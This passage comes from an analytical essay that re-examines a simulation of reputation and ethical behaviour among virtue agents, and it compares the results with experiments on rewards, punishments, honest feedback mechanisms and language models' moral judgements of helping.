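The four-factor condition for reputation to deter a bad act gives a rough idea of how strong the incentive is here. Hegde and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their parameters are enough for an estimate. With a theft weight of 0.03, a theft costs the thief up to

$$0.8 \times 0.03 \times 5 = 0.12$$

in each later everyday exchange, because 80 per cent of agents think less of it and each unit of opinion brings in 5 units of wealth. The thief gained 20, so the theft backfires only after about 167 exchanges. At 1.9 exchanges per iteration, that takes about 88 iterations. It is a coincidence that this matches the 88 iterations in the table, which compares the total wealth of whole groups.

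A virtue agent that doesn't steal has to give, however, so it loses 20 units instead of gaining 20. Compared with giving, stealing leaves the agent 40 units better off but lowers the opinion of those who hear about it by 0.04. The agent then loses up to 0.16 units per exchange, and at that rate its losses outweigh the gain after about 250 exchanges, or 130 iterations. With the lightest weights in the table this takes about 714 exchanges, and with the heaviest about 143.

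A selfish agent would therefore do better to give early in a 1,500-iteration run and steal near the end. These are minimum times because they assume that the fall in opinion lasts. An agent that everyone already rates at 0 loses nothing more by stealing again.

The same arithmetic also indicates how much the choice of targets helps the more ethical agents early on. If agents chose targets at random and everyday exchanges did not affect opinions, the more and less ethical agents would have equal incomes after about 130 iterations with the default weights. The more ethical agents would then need another 130 iterations to make up their earlier shortfall. In the simulation they took the lead after 88 iterations, about a third of the 260 this would require. This is probably because successful thieves soon become richer and less popular than their neighbours, so other thieves rob them, while agents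 that give become poorer and more popular, so they receive gifts.

### A few ethical agents among many thieves

In another experiment, Hegde and colleagues tested whether a small ethical minority benefits the whole society. Ninety of 100 agents had a level of ethics of 0.1 in one set of simulations and 0.2 in the other. The remaining ten shared a higher level, which varied from 0.4 to 0.9 between simulations. The society's total wealth rose steeply with these ten agents' level of ethics.

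The extra wealth comes from everyday exchanges, in which each unit of cooperation creates a surplus of 3. The gifts only move wealth between agents, but the ten agents earn good reputations by giving them. Their neighbours, mostly thieves, respond by cooperating with them more, which makes the society richer.

Total wealth in the simulation depends on what agents think of one another, and thefts reduce it only by lowering those opinions, so the same society would be richer if its thieves stole just as often but nobody heard about it. Real theft also causes damage that the simulation leaves out, such as broken locks and money spent on guards. Total wealth in this model is therefore a poor measure of whether ethical behaviour makes a society better off.

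The amounts also look wrong. The scale on the plot of total wealth runs from 1.2 to 1.8 million units, but an everyday exchange creates at most 6 units, so 100 agents taking 1,500 turns each can add at most 900,000 to the 10,000 they start with. This experiment may have used more iterations or larger payoffs than the paper states, or the scale may be wrong. The direction of the result is still credible, because it follows from the rules of the model.

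### Tit-for-tat and other strategies

The last experiment compared virtue agents with four well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines tit-for-tat as cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Suspicious tit-for-tat does the same but starts by defecting. Grim trigger, as *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes it, cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. The fourth strategy cooperates at a random level. These strategies are a useful comparison because research cited in *Nicer Than Humans* found that people also tend to play simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

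Hegde and colleagues added 50 agents with each strategy to 250 virtue agents. To let these agents take part in moral interactions, they treated a gift as cooperation and a theft as defection, and had the agents pick their targets at random. From highest to lowest, the groups ranked as follows:

| Rank | By wealth | By reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | Virtue agents at 0.9 |
| 2 | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
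| 3 | Virtue agents at 0.9 | Virtue agents at 0.7 |
| 4 | Virtue agents at 0.7 | Grim trigger |
| 5 | Virtue agents at 0.5 | Random |
| 6 | Virtue agents at 0.3 | Virtue agents at 0.5 |
| 7 | Virtue agents at 0.1 | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
| 8 | Random | Virtue agents at 0.3 |
| 9 | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Virtue agents at 0.1 |

Hegde and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat earned a better reputation than suspicious tit-for-tat, as expected of the more cooperative strategy. This is some evidence that reputation in the model reflects what people would call ethical conduct.

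The two rankings do not match, though. Among virtue agents, a better reputation always went with more wealth. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger both ended richer than the virtue agents at 0.9 despite having worse reputations, and the virtue agents at 0.1 had the worst reputation of all but were not the poorest. This is probably partly because tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to how a partner has treated them. They can stop cooperating with a partner that gives nothing back, whereas a virtue agent keeps cooperating for as long as its neighbours speak well of the partner. In this society, an agent did best when it had a good reputation and also acted on its own experience.

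Suspicious tit-for-tat may have done badly because its opening defection has lasting effects. Two such agents never cooperate with each other. When one meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting, a pattern that *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls deadlock. Each then earns half what it would if both cooperated. But these pairings can explain only part of the result, since the two kinds of tit-for-tat made up 100 of the 450 agents.

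### What the design builds in

The link between reputation and wealth is partly an assumption of the model. Every virtue agent, including the worst thief, cooperates more with partners that others think well of. A selfish agent would have little reason to do this. It could save up to 2 units by withholding in an everyday exchange, and only one partner would think less of it. That partner's opinion would be at most 0.008 lower than if the agent had cooperated. The virtue agents cannot withhold in this way. The simulation therefore shows how much a good reputation is worth when everyone rewards it, but not whether self-interested agents would go on rewarding it.

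It also limits what "ethical" means. Agents with ethics levels of 0.9 and 0.1 treat the same partner alike in everyday exchanges if their neighbours hold the same opinions, so the ethics level affects only about one turn in twenty. This society cannot include an agent that is honest in large matters and mean in small ones, or the reverse.

The published plots come from a single set of simulations. Hegde and colleagues write that they checked the results with other parameters and other random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run, but they don't report how much the results varied. This omission matters little for the broad finding that ethical agents end up richer, which the model's rules make likely, but more for exact figures such as the 88 iterations and for small differences between neighbouring groups, such as grim trigger and the virtue agents at 0.9.

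The simulation does not directly test whether agents would become less ethical, because each agent's level of ethics is fixed during a run. An agent that starts at 0.9 stays at 0.9 even if it could steal more without harming its reputation. The suggestion that agents might lower their standards comes from comparing groups with different fixed levels. If agents at 0.7 are as rich and as well regarded as agents at 0.9, an agent at 0.9 would seem to lose nothing by moving to 0.7.

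Hegde and colleagues suggest that a natural next step is to have agents revise their level of ethics based on past interactions, perhaps through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is a partial step in this direction. It studies pairs of learning agents in three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and gives them different moral rewards, some for the consequences of their acts and some for following norms.

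## Societies that weigh good acts more, bad acts more, or both equally

How a society weighs donations against thefts determines whether an agent at 0.9 can drop to 0.7 without harm. Hegde and colleagues compared six societies that differed only in these two weights. Each had 550 virtue agents at eleven levels of ethics and ran for 1,500 iterations. Two societies had a negativity bias, two had a positivity bias and two had no bias.

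In all six, more ethical agents generally ended up richer and better regarded. The societies differed in where on the ethics scale a change mattered most.

Under negativity bias, reputation and wealth rose steeply among the more ethical agents and only slightly among the less ethical. Hegde and colleagues infer that such a society may widen the ethical gap between agents. Ethical agents gain by becoming more ethical, while unethical agents have little reputation to lose and may become less ethical for short-term gains.

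Under positivity bias, the steep part was at the other end of the scale. Unethical agents had much to gain by improving, but above a level of about 0.4, reputation and wealth hardly changed. Hegde and colleagues expect agents in such a society to become more alike, partly because those above 0.4 might become less ethical as long as their reputation did not suffer. (One of Hegde and colleagues' conference slides has "divergent" for this case, but the rest of the slide agrees with the paper, so this is probably a slip.)

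Without bias, the curves were steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Hegde and colleagues conclude that bias-free societies give agents no strong incentive to change.

An agent at a level of 0.4 steals at three out of five opportunities, yet in a society with positivity bias, its reputation is nearly as good as that of an agent that almost never steals.

### Why reputation stops responding

A rough formula explains most of this pattern. It does not come from the paper, and it ignores chance and the small changes in opinion that follow everyday exchanges. With a 5 per cent chance of a gift or theft on each of 1,500 turns, and news reaching 80 per cent of agents, an observer hears of about

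$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 1500 = 60$$

of an agent's gifts and thefts, of which a share ε are gifts. If $w_d$ is the donation weight and $w_t$ the theft weight, the agent's reputation starts at 0.5 and ends at about

$$0.5 + 60\,[\varepsilon w_d - (1-\varepsilon)\,w_t]$$

unless this is below 0 or above 1, in which case it is 0 or 1. The upper limit is the reputation ceiling. Once everyone rates an agent at 1, its good acts no longer count.

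With Hegde and colleagues' default weights of 0.01 and 0.03, the formula simplifies to 2.4ε − 1.3. This reaches 0 at a level of ethics of 0.54 and 1 at a level of 0.96. Between these levels is the responsive range, in which a change in conduct still changes reputation. The six societies have very different ranges:

| Society | Donation weight | Theft weight | Responsive range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
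| Negativity bias | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Bias-free | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Bias-free | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Positivity bias | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Positivity bias | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 to 0.40 |

In the two societies with positivity bias, reputation stops rising at 0.46 and 0.40, close to the 0.4 that Hegde and colleagues mention. The formula matches their timing less well, because it implies that some reputations keep changing for more than 900 iterations, whereas they report little change after a few hundred. The limits of the ranges are therefore approximate.

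Three of the societies have weights that add up to 0.04, which makes them easy to compare. Suppose an agent lowers its level of ethics from 0.9 to 0.5 at the start of a run. It then steals instead of giving at about 30 of its 75 opportunities, which leaves it 1,200 units better off before any loss of cooperation. Its final reputation changes as follows:

| Society | Reputation at 0.9 | Reputation at 0.5 |
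|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias (0.01, 0.03) | 0.86 | 0 |
| Bias-free (0.02, 0.02) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Positivity bias (0.03, 0.01) | 1 | 1 |

Conduct that ruins an agent in one society goes unpunished in another. Under positivity bias, one gift offsets three thefts, so an agent's reputation rises if it gives more than a quarter of the time. At a level of 0.5, its reputation rises slowly but still reaches the maximum before the run ends.

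Agents can also get stuck at the lowest reputation. Under negativity bias, an agent that raises its rate of giving from 0.2 to 0.5 gives up about 900 units but still ends with a reputation of 0. Its reputation would improve only if it gave more than half the time.

### How steep the range is, and where it lies

The sum of the weights determines how steeply reputation rises within the responsive range. If they add up to 0.04, raising the level of ethics by 0.1 raises reputation by 0.24, whatever the bias. The ratio of the weights determines where the range lies. Gifts and thefts cancel out at a level of ethics of

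$$\frac{w_t}{w_d + w_t}$$

which is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in the three societies just compared.

The claim that bias-free societies give no strong incentive therefore needs qualifying. In the bias-free society with weights of 0.02, an agent at 0.5 has as much reputation to gain or lose from a small change as any agent in the two biased societies with the same sum. Only agents near the extremes have little incentive. The chosen weights also made bias-free societies look weaker than they need be, because they added up to 0.02 and 0.04 in those societies but 0.04 and 0.07 in the biased ones.

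Smaller weights widen the range over which reputation responds to conduct. With both weights at 0.01, that range covers almost the whole scale, and few agents reach the maximum. But stealing instead of giving then takes about 260 iterations to become a net loss, twice as long as with weights that add up to 0.04 and more than three times as long as with 0.02 and 0.05. Small weights would therefore suit a society whose members stay for a long time, and large weights would suit one whose members come and go.

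The range also narrows over time because opinions accumulate. Doubling the length of the run affects final reputations in the same way as doubling both weights. After 3,000 iterations, the range would shrink to 0.65–0.85 under negativity bias and 0.15–0.35 under positivity bias. In a long-lived society of this kind, most agents end up with a reputation near 0 or near 1, so reputation does little to distinguish agents within the same group.

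### What a lapse would earn

The wealth curves that Hegde and colleagues describe for positivity bias are nearly flat at the top and do not show wealth falling as ethics rises. If well-regarded agents lost nothing by lapsing, the less ethical among them should have ended up richer, since they gave less and stole more.

This is probably because less ethical agents take longer to reach the ceiling. With weights of 0.03 and 0.01, an agent at 0.9 reaches it after about 480 iterations and one at 0.5 after about 1,250. In the meantime, others cooperate less with the agent at 0.5, so it loses roughly 1,800 units over the run, more than the 1,200 it gains from its thefts. Between levels of 0.6 and 0.99, the two effects almost cancel out, and estimated wealth varies by less than 250 units.

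By the same estimate, an agent that stays at 0.5 rather than 0.9 ends up about 600 units poorer under positivity bias, 4,100 poorer without bias and 5,500 poorer under negativity bias. The order is more reliable than the amounts. In the default society, this method puts the most ethical agents about 7,200 units ahead of the least ethical, while Hegde and colleagues report a difference of only about 4,000 between the richest and poorest agents. The estimate leaves out thieves' preference for rich victims, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

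These comparisons understate the temptation because the agents' level of ethics never changes. An agent that earns a perfect reputation before lapsing avoids the slow climb in reputation. Under positivity bias, a theft lowers the opinion of those who hear of it by 0.01, and the next gift they hear of restores it. If the agent's level of ethics drops from 0.9 to 0.5 once its reputation is perfect, it keeps an average reputation of about 0.99. It gains 0.8 units per iteration from extra thefts and fewer gifts, and loses only about 0.1 in cooperation.

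How far would a selfish agent lapse once it had reached the ceiling? The bias-free society with weights of 0.02 is the easiest to work out. If the agent steals with probability *p* when it has the opportunity, and *p* is less than one-half, its reputation in the long run will average

$$1 - \frac{0.02\,p}{1-2p}$$

Each unit of reputation brings in 9.5 units of wealth per iteration, because there are 1.9 exchanges and each is worth up to 5. Stealing instead of giving brings in 40 units at each opportunity, or 2 per iteration if the agent always steals. Compared with never stealing, the agent therefore gains

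$$2p - \frac{0.19\,p}{1-2p}$$

per iteration. This is greatest when *p* is about 0.35, which corresponds to a level of ethics of 0.65. The same method gives these results for the three societies:

| Society | Most profitable level of ethics | Average reputation at that level | Gain per iteration over never stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias (0.01, 0.03) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Bias-free (0.02, 0.02) | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
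| Positivity bias (0.03, 0.01) | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

A selfish agent with a perfect reputation would steal at least occasionally in all three societies, and hardly anyone would think less of it. It would do best to steal at about one in eight opportunities under negativity bias and about three in five under positivity bias.

Positivity bias is better at encouraging thieves to reform. An agent with a reputation of 0 that never steals again can reach the ceiling in about 830 iterations under positivity bias, but needs 2,500 under negativity bias. But if agents in a society with positivity bias do become more alike, they may approach a level at which they steal more often than they give.

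### Rewards and punishments in experiments

Hegde and colleagues observe that modern societies focus on punishing bad conduct, and suggest that rewarding good conduct may be a stronger incentive. In Research Outreach's *Understanding ethics in society via artificial intelligence and game theory* (2022), a summary for general readers, Rao repeats the suggestion but does not mention that well-regarded agents might lapse. The simulation supports the suggestion for agents with low levels of ethics, but supports the opposite for agents that already behave well.

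The paper also cites experiments as evidence that rewards secure cooperation better than punishments, but one of them did not test rewards. Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. This option raised the share of cooperative choices from 21 to 52 per cent when cooperation gave the other player twice what it cost, and from 43 to 60 per cent when it gave three times as much. Punishing did not raise average payoffs, but that does not show whether rewards produce more cooperation.

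Studies that do allow a comparison do not clearly show whether punishment or reward raises cooperation more. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 estimates from earlier experiments. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. In repeated games the effects were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.81. In games played only once they were 0.32 and 0.16, and reward's effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A later review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, also concludes that it is unclear which works better, although it cites evidence that rewards leave groups with higher payoffs.

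The largest recent experiment suggests there may be no general answer. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues recruited 7,100 people to play games in which each player could pay into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. They tested 360 versions, varying features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first wave of games, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully. Depending on the version, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 43 per cent or lowered it by as much as 44 per cent.

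Punishment worked much better when players could communicate, and consistently better when they could also reward each other. Alsobay and colleagues then asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of new versions. None did better than a statistical model, and the academics were no more accurate than the laypeople. This is a reason to be wary of general advice on the subject, including advice from a single simulation.

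Other experiments also suggest combining rewards and punishments. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, studied 280 students in games where a third party could reward or punish players, and found that cooperation rose greatly when both options were available. The best mixture may change as conduct improves. *First carrot, then stick* models how an institution should divide its budget between the two, and recommends starting with rewards and then switching to punishments. The responsive ranges support the same order, since a large donation weight gives agents a reason to improve while most are thieves, and a large theft weight gives them a reason not to slip back once most are fairly ethical.

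Whether punishments or rewards work better also depends on the circumstances. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when considered on its own, but rewards had the stronger effect when people could choose whether to take part. This favours rewards in markets, where customers and sellers can leave. In *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, where only group leaders could use the incentives, the power to punish kept cooperation more stable than the power to reward.

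None of these experiments directly tests the weights given to donation and theft. In most of them, rewards and punishments change what people earn, whereas in the simulation they change what others think of an agent. An observer loses nothing by lowering an opinion, so the finding that punishers pay for their punishments does not carry over. However, Balliet and colleagues found that incentives had less effect when they were free to give, perhaps because people who pay to reward or punish show that they care about the group. If so, disapproval in the simulation may have less effect than the experiments suggest.

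Disapproval can still reduce a society's wealth, because agents cooperate less with those they think badly of. With the same eleven levels of ethics, the formula gives an average final reputation of 0.73 under positivity bias (0.03, 0.01) and 0.27 under negativity bias (0.01, 0.03). Everyday exchanges would then create nearly three times as much wealth in the society with positivity bias, even though agents steal just as often in both.

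Rewards may also work better when other people can see them. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* suggests that a public reward persuades future partners that they would benefit from cooperating with the person who gave it. It also cites an experiment in which anonymous rewards raised cooperation only temporarily. The donation weight resembles a public reward because most of the society hears about each gift, but it doesn't improve the reputation of those who give the praise.

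Either reward or punishment can also strengthen a harmful norm. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* reports an experiment in which contributing to the common pool made the group worse off. Average contributions were 3.9 without incentives, 5.4 when players could punish each other, 7.2 when they could reward each other and 10.8 when they could do both. A large donation weight therefore helps a society only if the acts that earn reputation are worth encouraging.

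### Ways around the ceiling

Changing the weights moves the responsive range, but agents above it still have no reputational reason to behave better. Hegde and colleagues do not test any remedies, but their parameters are enough to estimate how some would work.

One remedy is to let opinions fade. Suppose each opinion moves back towards 0.5 by a small fraction λ of the remaining distance in every iteration. An agent with a good reputation then has to keep earning it. Instead of accumulating for as long as the society lasts, reputation settles at about

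$$0.5 + \frac{0.04}{\lambda}\,[\varepsilon w_d - (1-\varepsilon)\,w_t]$$

With weights of 0.03 for gifts and 0.01 for thefts and a λ of 0.0024, an opinion loses half its distance from 0.5 in about 290 iterations. Only an agent that never steals averages a reputation of 1. An agent at 0.9 has a reputation of 0.93, and one at 0.5 has 0.67. An agent that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 still earns an extra 0.8 units per iteration, but now loses about 2.5 through reduced cooperation. It therefore no longer gains by lapsing, even though the society still rewards gifts more than it penalises thefts.

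If opinions fade too fast, losing half their distance from 0.5 in fewer than about 90 iterations, others forget a theft before the thief has lost more than it gained. Fading also lets thieves get back to a reputation of 0.5 just by waiting.

Another remedy is to make the effect of an act depend on the observer's current opinion of the agent. A gift could raise that opinion by 2 per cent of its distance from 1, and a theft could lower it by 2 per cent of its distance from 0. Gifts would then count for more than thefts when an agent's reputation is poor, as under positivity bias, and for less when it is excellent, as under negativity bias. Reputation would settle near the agent's level of ethics, so an agent with an ethics level of 0.9 would earn a reputation of about 0.9, and reputation would respond to changes in ethics across the whole scale.

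However, this rule takes longer to deter bad acts. A theft in place of a gift would become a net loss after about 300 iterations, compared with about 130 in the bias-free society with weights of 0.02. Using 5 per cent instead of 2 would shorten the delay, but each act would change reputations more.

Neither remedy works if partners treat all good reputations alike. They did so in Nowak and Sigmund's model, where many players stopped helping once their scores were high enough that most partners would help them.

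## Bad acts that are not seen, not reported or not condemned

A reputation ceiling protects only agents that others already rate highly. But any agent can behave badly without losing reputation if nobody sees the act, if witnesses stay silent or lie, if observers see nothing wrong with it, or if the agent shares its reputation with others.

### Acts that nobody sees

Deterrence falls in proportion to the share of agents who learn of a bad act. The table shows this for the earlier donation-game example, in which a refusal lowered opinions by 0.1 and affected ten later encounters. It also shows how long it takes, in the simulation by Hegde and colleagues, before stealing instead of giving leaves an agent worse off:

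| Share who learn of the act | Loss from a refusal that saves 2 | Iterations before a theft in place of a gift becomes a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 130 |
| 40% | 2 | 260 |
| 20% | 1 | 530 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 2,100 |

A run lasts 1,500 iterations, so stealing benefits an agent throughout if fewer than about 7 per cent of agents hear of each theft.

In practice, others see only some of an agent's acts. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models a society in which others are likely to see public acts but only occasionally see private ones. An "honest" agent helps in both settings, and a "hypocritical" one helps only in public. Suppose a hypocrite saves 2 with each private refusal, others discover one refusal in ten, and each discovery loses it a gift of 5. Its average loss per refusal is then 0.5, which is less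 than the 2 it saves.

Random inspection can make hypocrisy unprofitable without checking every act. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents normally hear of a refusal, and that an inspector checks some acts at random and tells everyone the results. With the figures from the first example, an agent that refuses loses 5 if the inspector checks the act and 0.5 if not. On average, it loses more than it gains by refusing once the inspector checks more than a third of all acts. If a published finding lowers opinions by 0.3 instead of 0.1, checking about one act in ten is enough.

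Harsher consequences therefore allow fewer inspections, but they also make the inspector's mistakes more serious, since an honest agent that the inspector wrongly accuses would lose 15. Inspections must also be unpredictable, because an agent that knows which acts the inspector will check can behave well only in those acts.

Even a slight risk of discovery may deter bad acts if the consequences are severe. If others see one act in twenty and helping means losing 2, an agent is better off helping only if being seen to refuse means losing more than 40. *Why humans might help strangers* suggests that people may have evolved to behave as if someone were usually watching, because wrongly assuming that they are alone could harm them more than helping unseen. People still tend to cooperate more in public than in anonymous laboratory games, so this habit, if it exists, does not fully replace real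 observers.

### Witnesses who stay silent or lie

A witness must also tell others what it saw, and it may have little reason to. Warning others about a bad seller takes a customer's time and mainly benefits later customers. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, add that clients may consider what they have learned too valuable to share. A regular client might complain falsely if complaints lower a seller's prices, or keep quiet to avoid losing a supplier if complaints could drive the seller out of the market. Even so, traders left feedback on more than half of eBay transactions, according to research that Jurca and Faltings cite.

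A reputation system can encourage honesty by paying clients according to how their reports compare with those of other clients. Suppose a web service is equally likely to be good or poor, and that 5 per cent of requests to a good service fail, compared with 40 per cent to a poor one. A client whose request failed will suspect that the service is poor, and should estimate a 36 per cent chance that another client's request also failed, compared with 19 per cent if their own request had succeeded.

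A fixed payment for matching reports would encourage lying here, because even a client whose request failed expects the other client to report a success. But if the system pays 3 when both report a failure and 1 when both report a success, a client can expect to earn:

| What happened to the client's request | If it reports a failure | If it reports a success |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | 1.08 | 0.64 |
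| It succeeded | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Honesty earns more in both cases, as long as the other client is honest. Jurca and Faltings credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with designing payments on this principle, and note that the payments can be large enough to offset the cost of reporting and any reward for lying. In this example, the payments would have to be more than 2.25 times as large to outweigh a bribe of 1 for hiding a failure.

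However, the clients could collude by always reporting a failure. Each would then earn 3 every time, and their reports would carry no information about the service.

The payments also depend on the provider treating all clients alike, so that one client's experience is evidence of another's. But a barber can choose to give one customer a sloppy shave and the rest a good one. The others' reports will then be favourable, and paying the victim to agree with them could reward him for keeping quiet.

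For such cases, Jurca and Faltings propose relying on repeat business. The provider can first admit a failure and refund the client. If the provider claims the service was good and the client disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the system records a complaint against the provider and charges the client a small fine. The fine would deter even a justified complaint in a one-off deal, but a regular client can also punish the provider by leaving for good.

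In their example, a pizza costs 1 delivered or 1.2 at a restaurant. The client values a hot pizza at 2 and a cold one at nothing, and prompt delivery costs the pizzeria 0.8. With a plausible value for the pizzeria's patience, the threat of losing the client keeps it honest if she orders at least once every six weeks.

The customer may still tolerate an occasional late delivery and not report it. Eating at the restaurant leaves her 0.8 better off each time, while a delivered pizza leaves her 1 better off if it is hot and 1 worse off if it is cold. If more than one delivery in ten arrives cold, she does better at the restaurant, so at most 10 per cent of reports can be false. If the restaurant lowered its price to 1.1, the limit would fall to 5 per cent. Competition therefore makes both the deliveries and the reports more reliable.

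A client can also earn a reputation for complaining. Jurca and Faltings calculate that if the pizzeria believes 20 per cent of clients always report honestly, it will deliberately deliver late at most three times to a client who complains every time. If it believes the figure is 40 per cent, it will do so at most once. An ordinary client can therefore get better service by acting like an honest one, provided the pizzeria believes some clients are honest.

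### Whether honest reports need ethical witnesses

Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, argues that under certain conditions nobody will report truthfully unless people believe that some agents are ethical. He counts an agent as non-ethical if its preferences do not depend directly on the truth, as with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

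Suppose an athlete gives two blood samples, and a different agency tests each one in turn. The second agency has the last sample, so nobody can contradict it. If it gains from finding the athlete guilty or from clearing them, it can report that result whatever the sample contains. If it doesn't care about the result, it has no reason to pay for the test. Its report therefore gives no information about the blood. The first agency knows this, so it cannot expect the second test to expose a lie or confirm the truth, and it has no reason to test its sample either.

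More samples would not help. Even with a thousand, each agency would be honest only if a later one might check its result, and the samples would eventually run out. No one can check the agency that uses the last sample, so it has no incentive to be honest. The agency before it foresees this and has no incentive either, and so on back to the first. As a result, none of them tests anything, even though plenty of evidence remains. Strulovici proves that this happens however the rewards and punishments are designed, and also when the number of samples is uncertain but very unlikely to be large.

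The result depends on four conditions: the agents do not care about the truth, the evidence can run out, nothing later reveals the truth to everyone, and the agents report one after another. A mathematical proof does not run out as evidence, because any number of people can check it. With evidence like this, agents can have a reason to be honest if they receive a reward when later reports support theirs and a penalty when later reports do not.

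This suggests that it is easier to get honest reports about an agent's disposition than about a single act. A theft may have only one witness and leave few traces. But if a thief's level of ethics stays the same, each new deal provides more evidence about it, and later partners can check earlier partners' reports.

Belief in ethical agents also prevents the unravelling. If everyone expects the second agency to tell the truth, the first can expect a penalty if the results differ, so it has a reason to test its sample properly. This works even if the belief is false. It can also work if ethical agents are rare, provided the rewards and punishments are large enough. If there is a one in ten chance that a later investigator is ethical, they need to be roughly ten times as large. An ethical investigator whom nobody trusts does not help, because nobody can use its report to judge the others.

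The payments that Jurca and Faltings discuss avoid the fourth condition, since clients can report independently instead of in sequence. Strulovici objects that whoever collects the reports may want a particular result and secretly help the agents coordinate their answers, so somebody has to monitor the collector. He mentions Rahman's proposal for checking monitors, in which an organisation asks agents to break a rule and sees whether the monitor reports it. The organisation already knows the rule was broken, so it needs no further witness. This works for airport security, where a fake violation does little harm, but not if the organisation and the agents can collude.

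Strulovici presents his result as a reference point and does not claim that truthful reporting fails in practice. The result suggests that a reputation system should not rely on incentives alone when evidence is scarce. A society may need some witnesses who are known to be honest before it can get the others to report truthfully.

### Judges who excuse bad acts

Accurate reports do not deter an act that observers consider acceptable. A seller who hides a fault without lying loses no standing among buyers who object only to lies. Reports also fail to deter bad acts that observers often excuse. If a gift has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, an agent gains by refusing a well-regarded recipient when observers excuse more than six in ten refusals. The limit is the same when observers mistake refusals for gifts.

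People who ask language models for advice may come to judge one another by the models' standards. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested these standards by giving 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation. The models had to call the potential helper good or bad. The descriptions varied the names and the kind of help, such as money or food.

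Almost all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but differed on whether refusing them was acceptable, so their judgements fell between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging. Two others leaned towards shunning, in which anyone who helps or refuses a person with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too.

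Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that all judged one another by the same rule and tended to copy whoever was earning more. Help was worth five times its cost. When everyone shared the same opinions, the four standard rules led to very different levels of cooperation:

| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Share of encounters in which agents helped |
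|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models' own rules produced cooperation rates between 50 and 75 per cent. GPT-4o's rule was similar to simple standing but produced less cooperation than expected, because GPT-4o sometimes excused people who refused to help someone with a good reputation.

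The ranking changed when each agent formed its own opinions instead of relying on a central record of reputations. Cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's rule but stayed moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which was close to image scoring. A judge that works well with a central record can therefore be a poor choice without one.

Telling models the purpose of their judgements did not reliably lead them to a better rule. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, although stern judging does much better when agents share opinions. Asking them to consider whether their verdict discouraged refusals made them stricter about refusals in general. It is probably safer to state exactly which refusals count as justified and then test the model's verdicts on a range of cases.

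In the simulation, everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict, which exaggerates any one model's influence. The simulation also uses each model's average verdict, but the judgements of nearly all the models varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people described, and even more with the situation. A person's reputation could therefore depend partly on their name. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may judge differently, since versions of the same family often did.

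### One bad member in a group

Helping is harder to judge when it benefits several people with different reputations. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies common-pool games like those in the punishment experiments, in which three players can each contribute 1 to the pool.

If three players each put 1 into a pool that is doubled and shared equally, each gains 1. If one player withholds its contribution, it gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each. The two contributors are still better off than if nobody had contributed, so they might be tempted to overlook the free rider.

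Wei and colleagues searched for combinations of an assessment rule and a way of behaving that would keep cooperation stable. They found 128 that kept payoffs above 90 per cent of the maximum and remained stable even when the pool grew by only 10 per cent. All of them follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute if both others have good reputations. If exactly one of the others has a bad reputation, a player in good standing should withhold, and observers should not lower its reputation for this.

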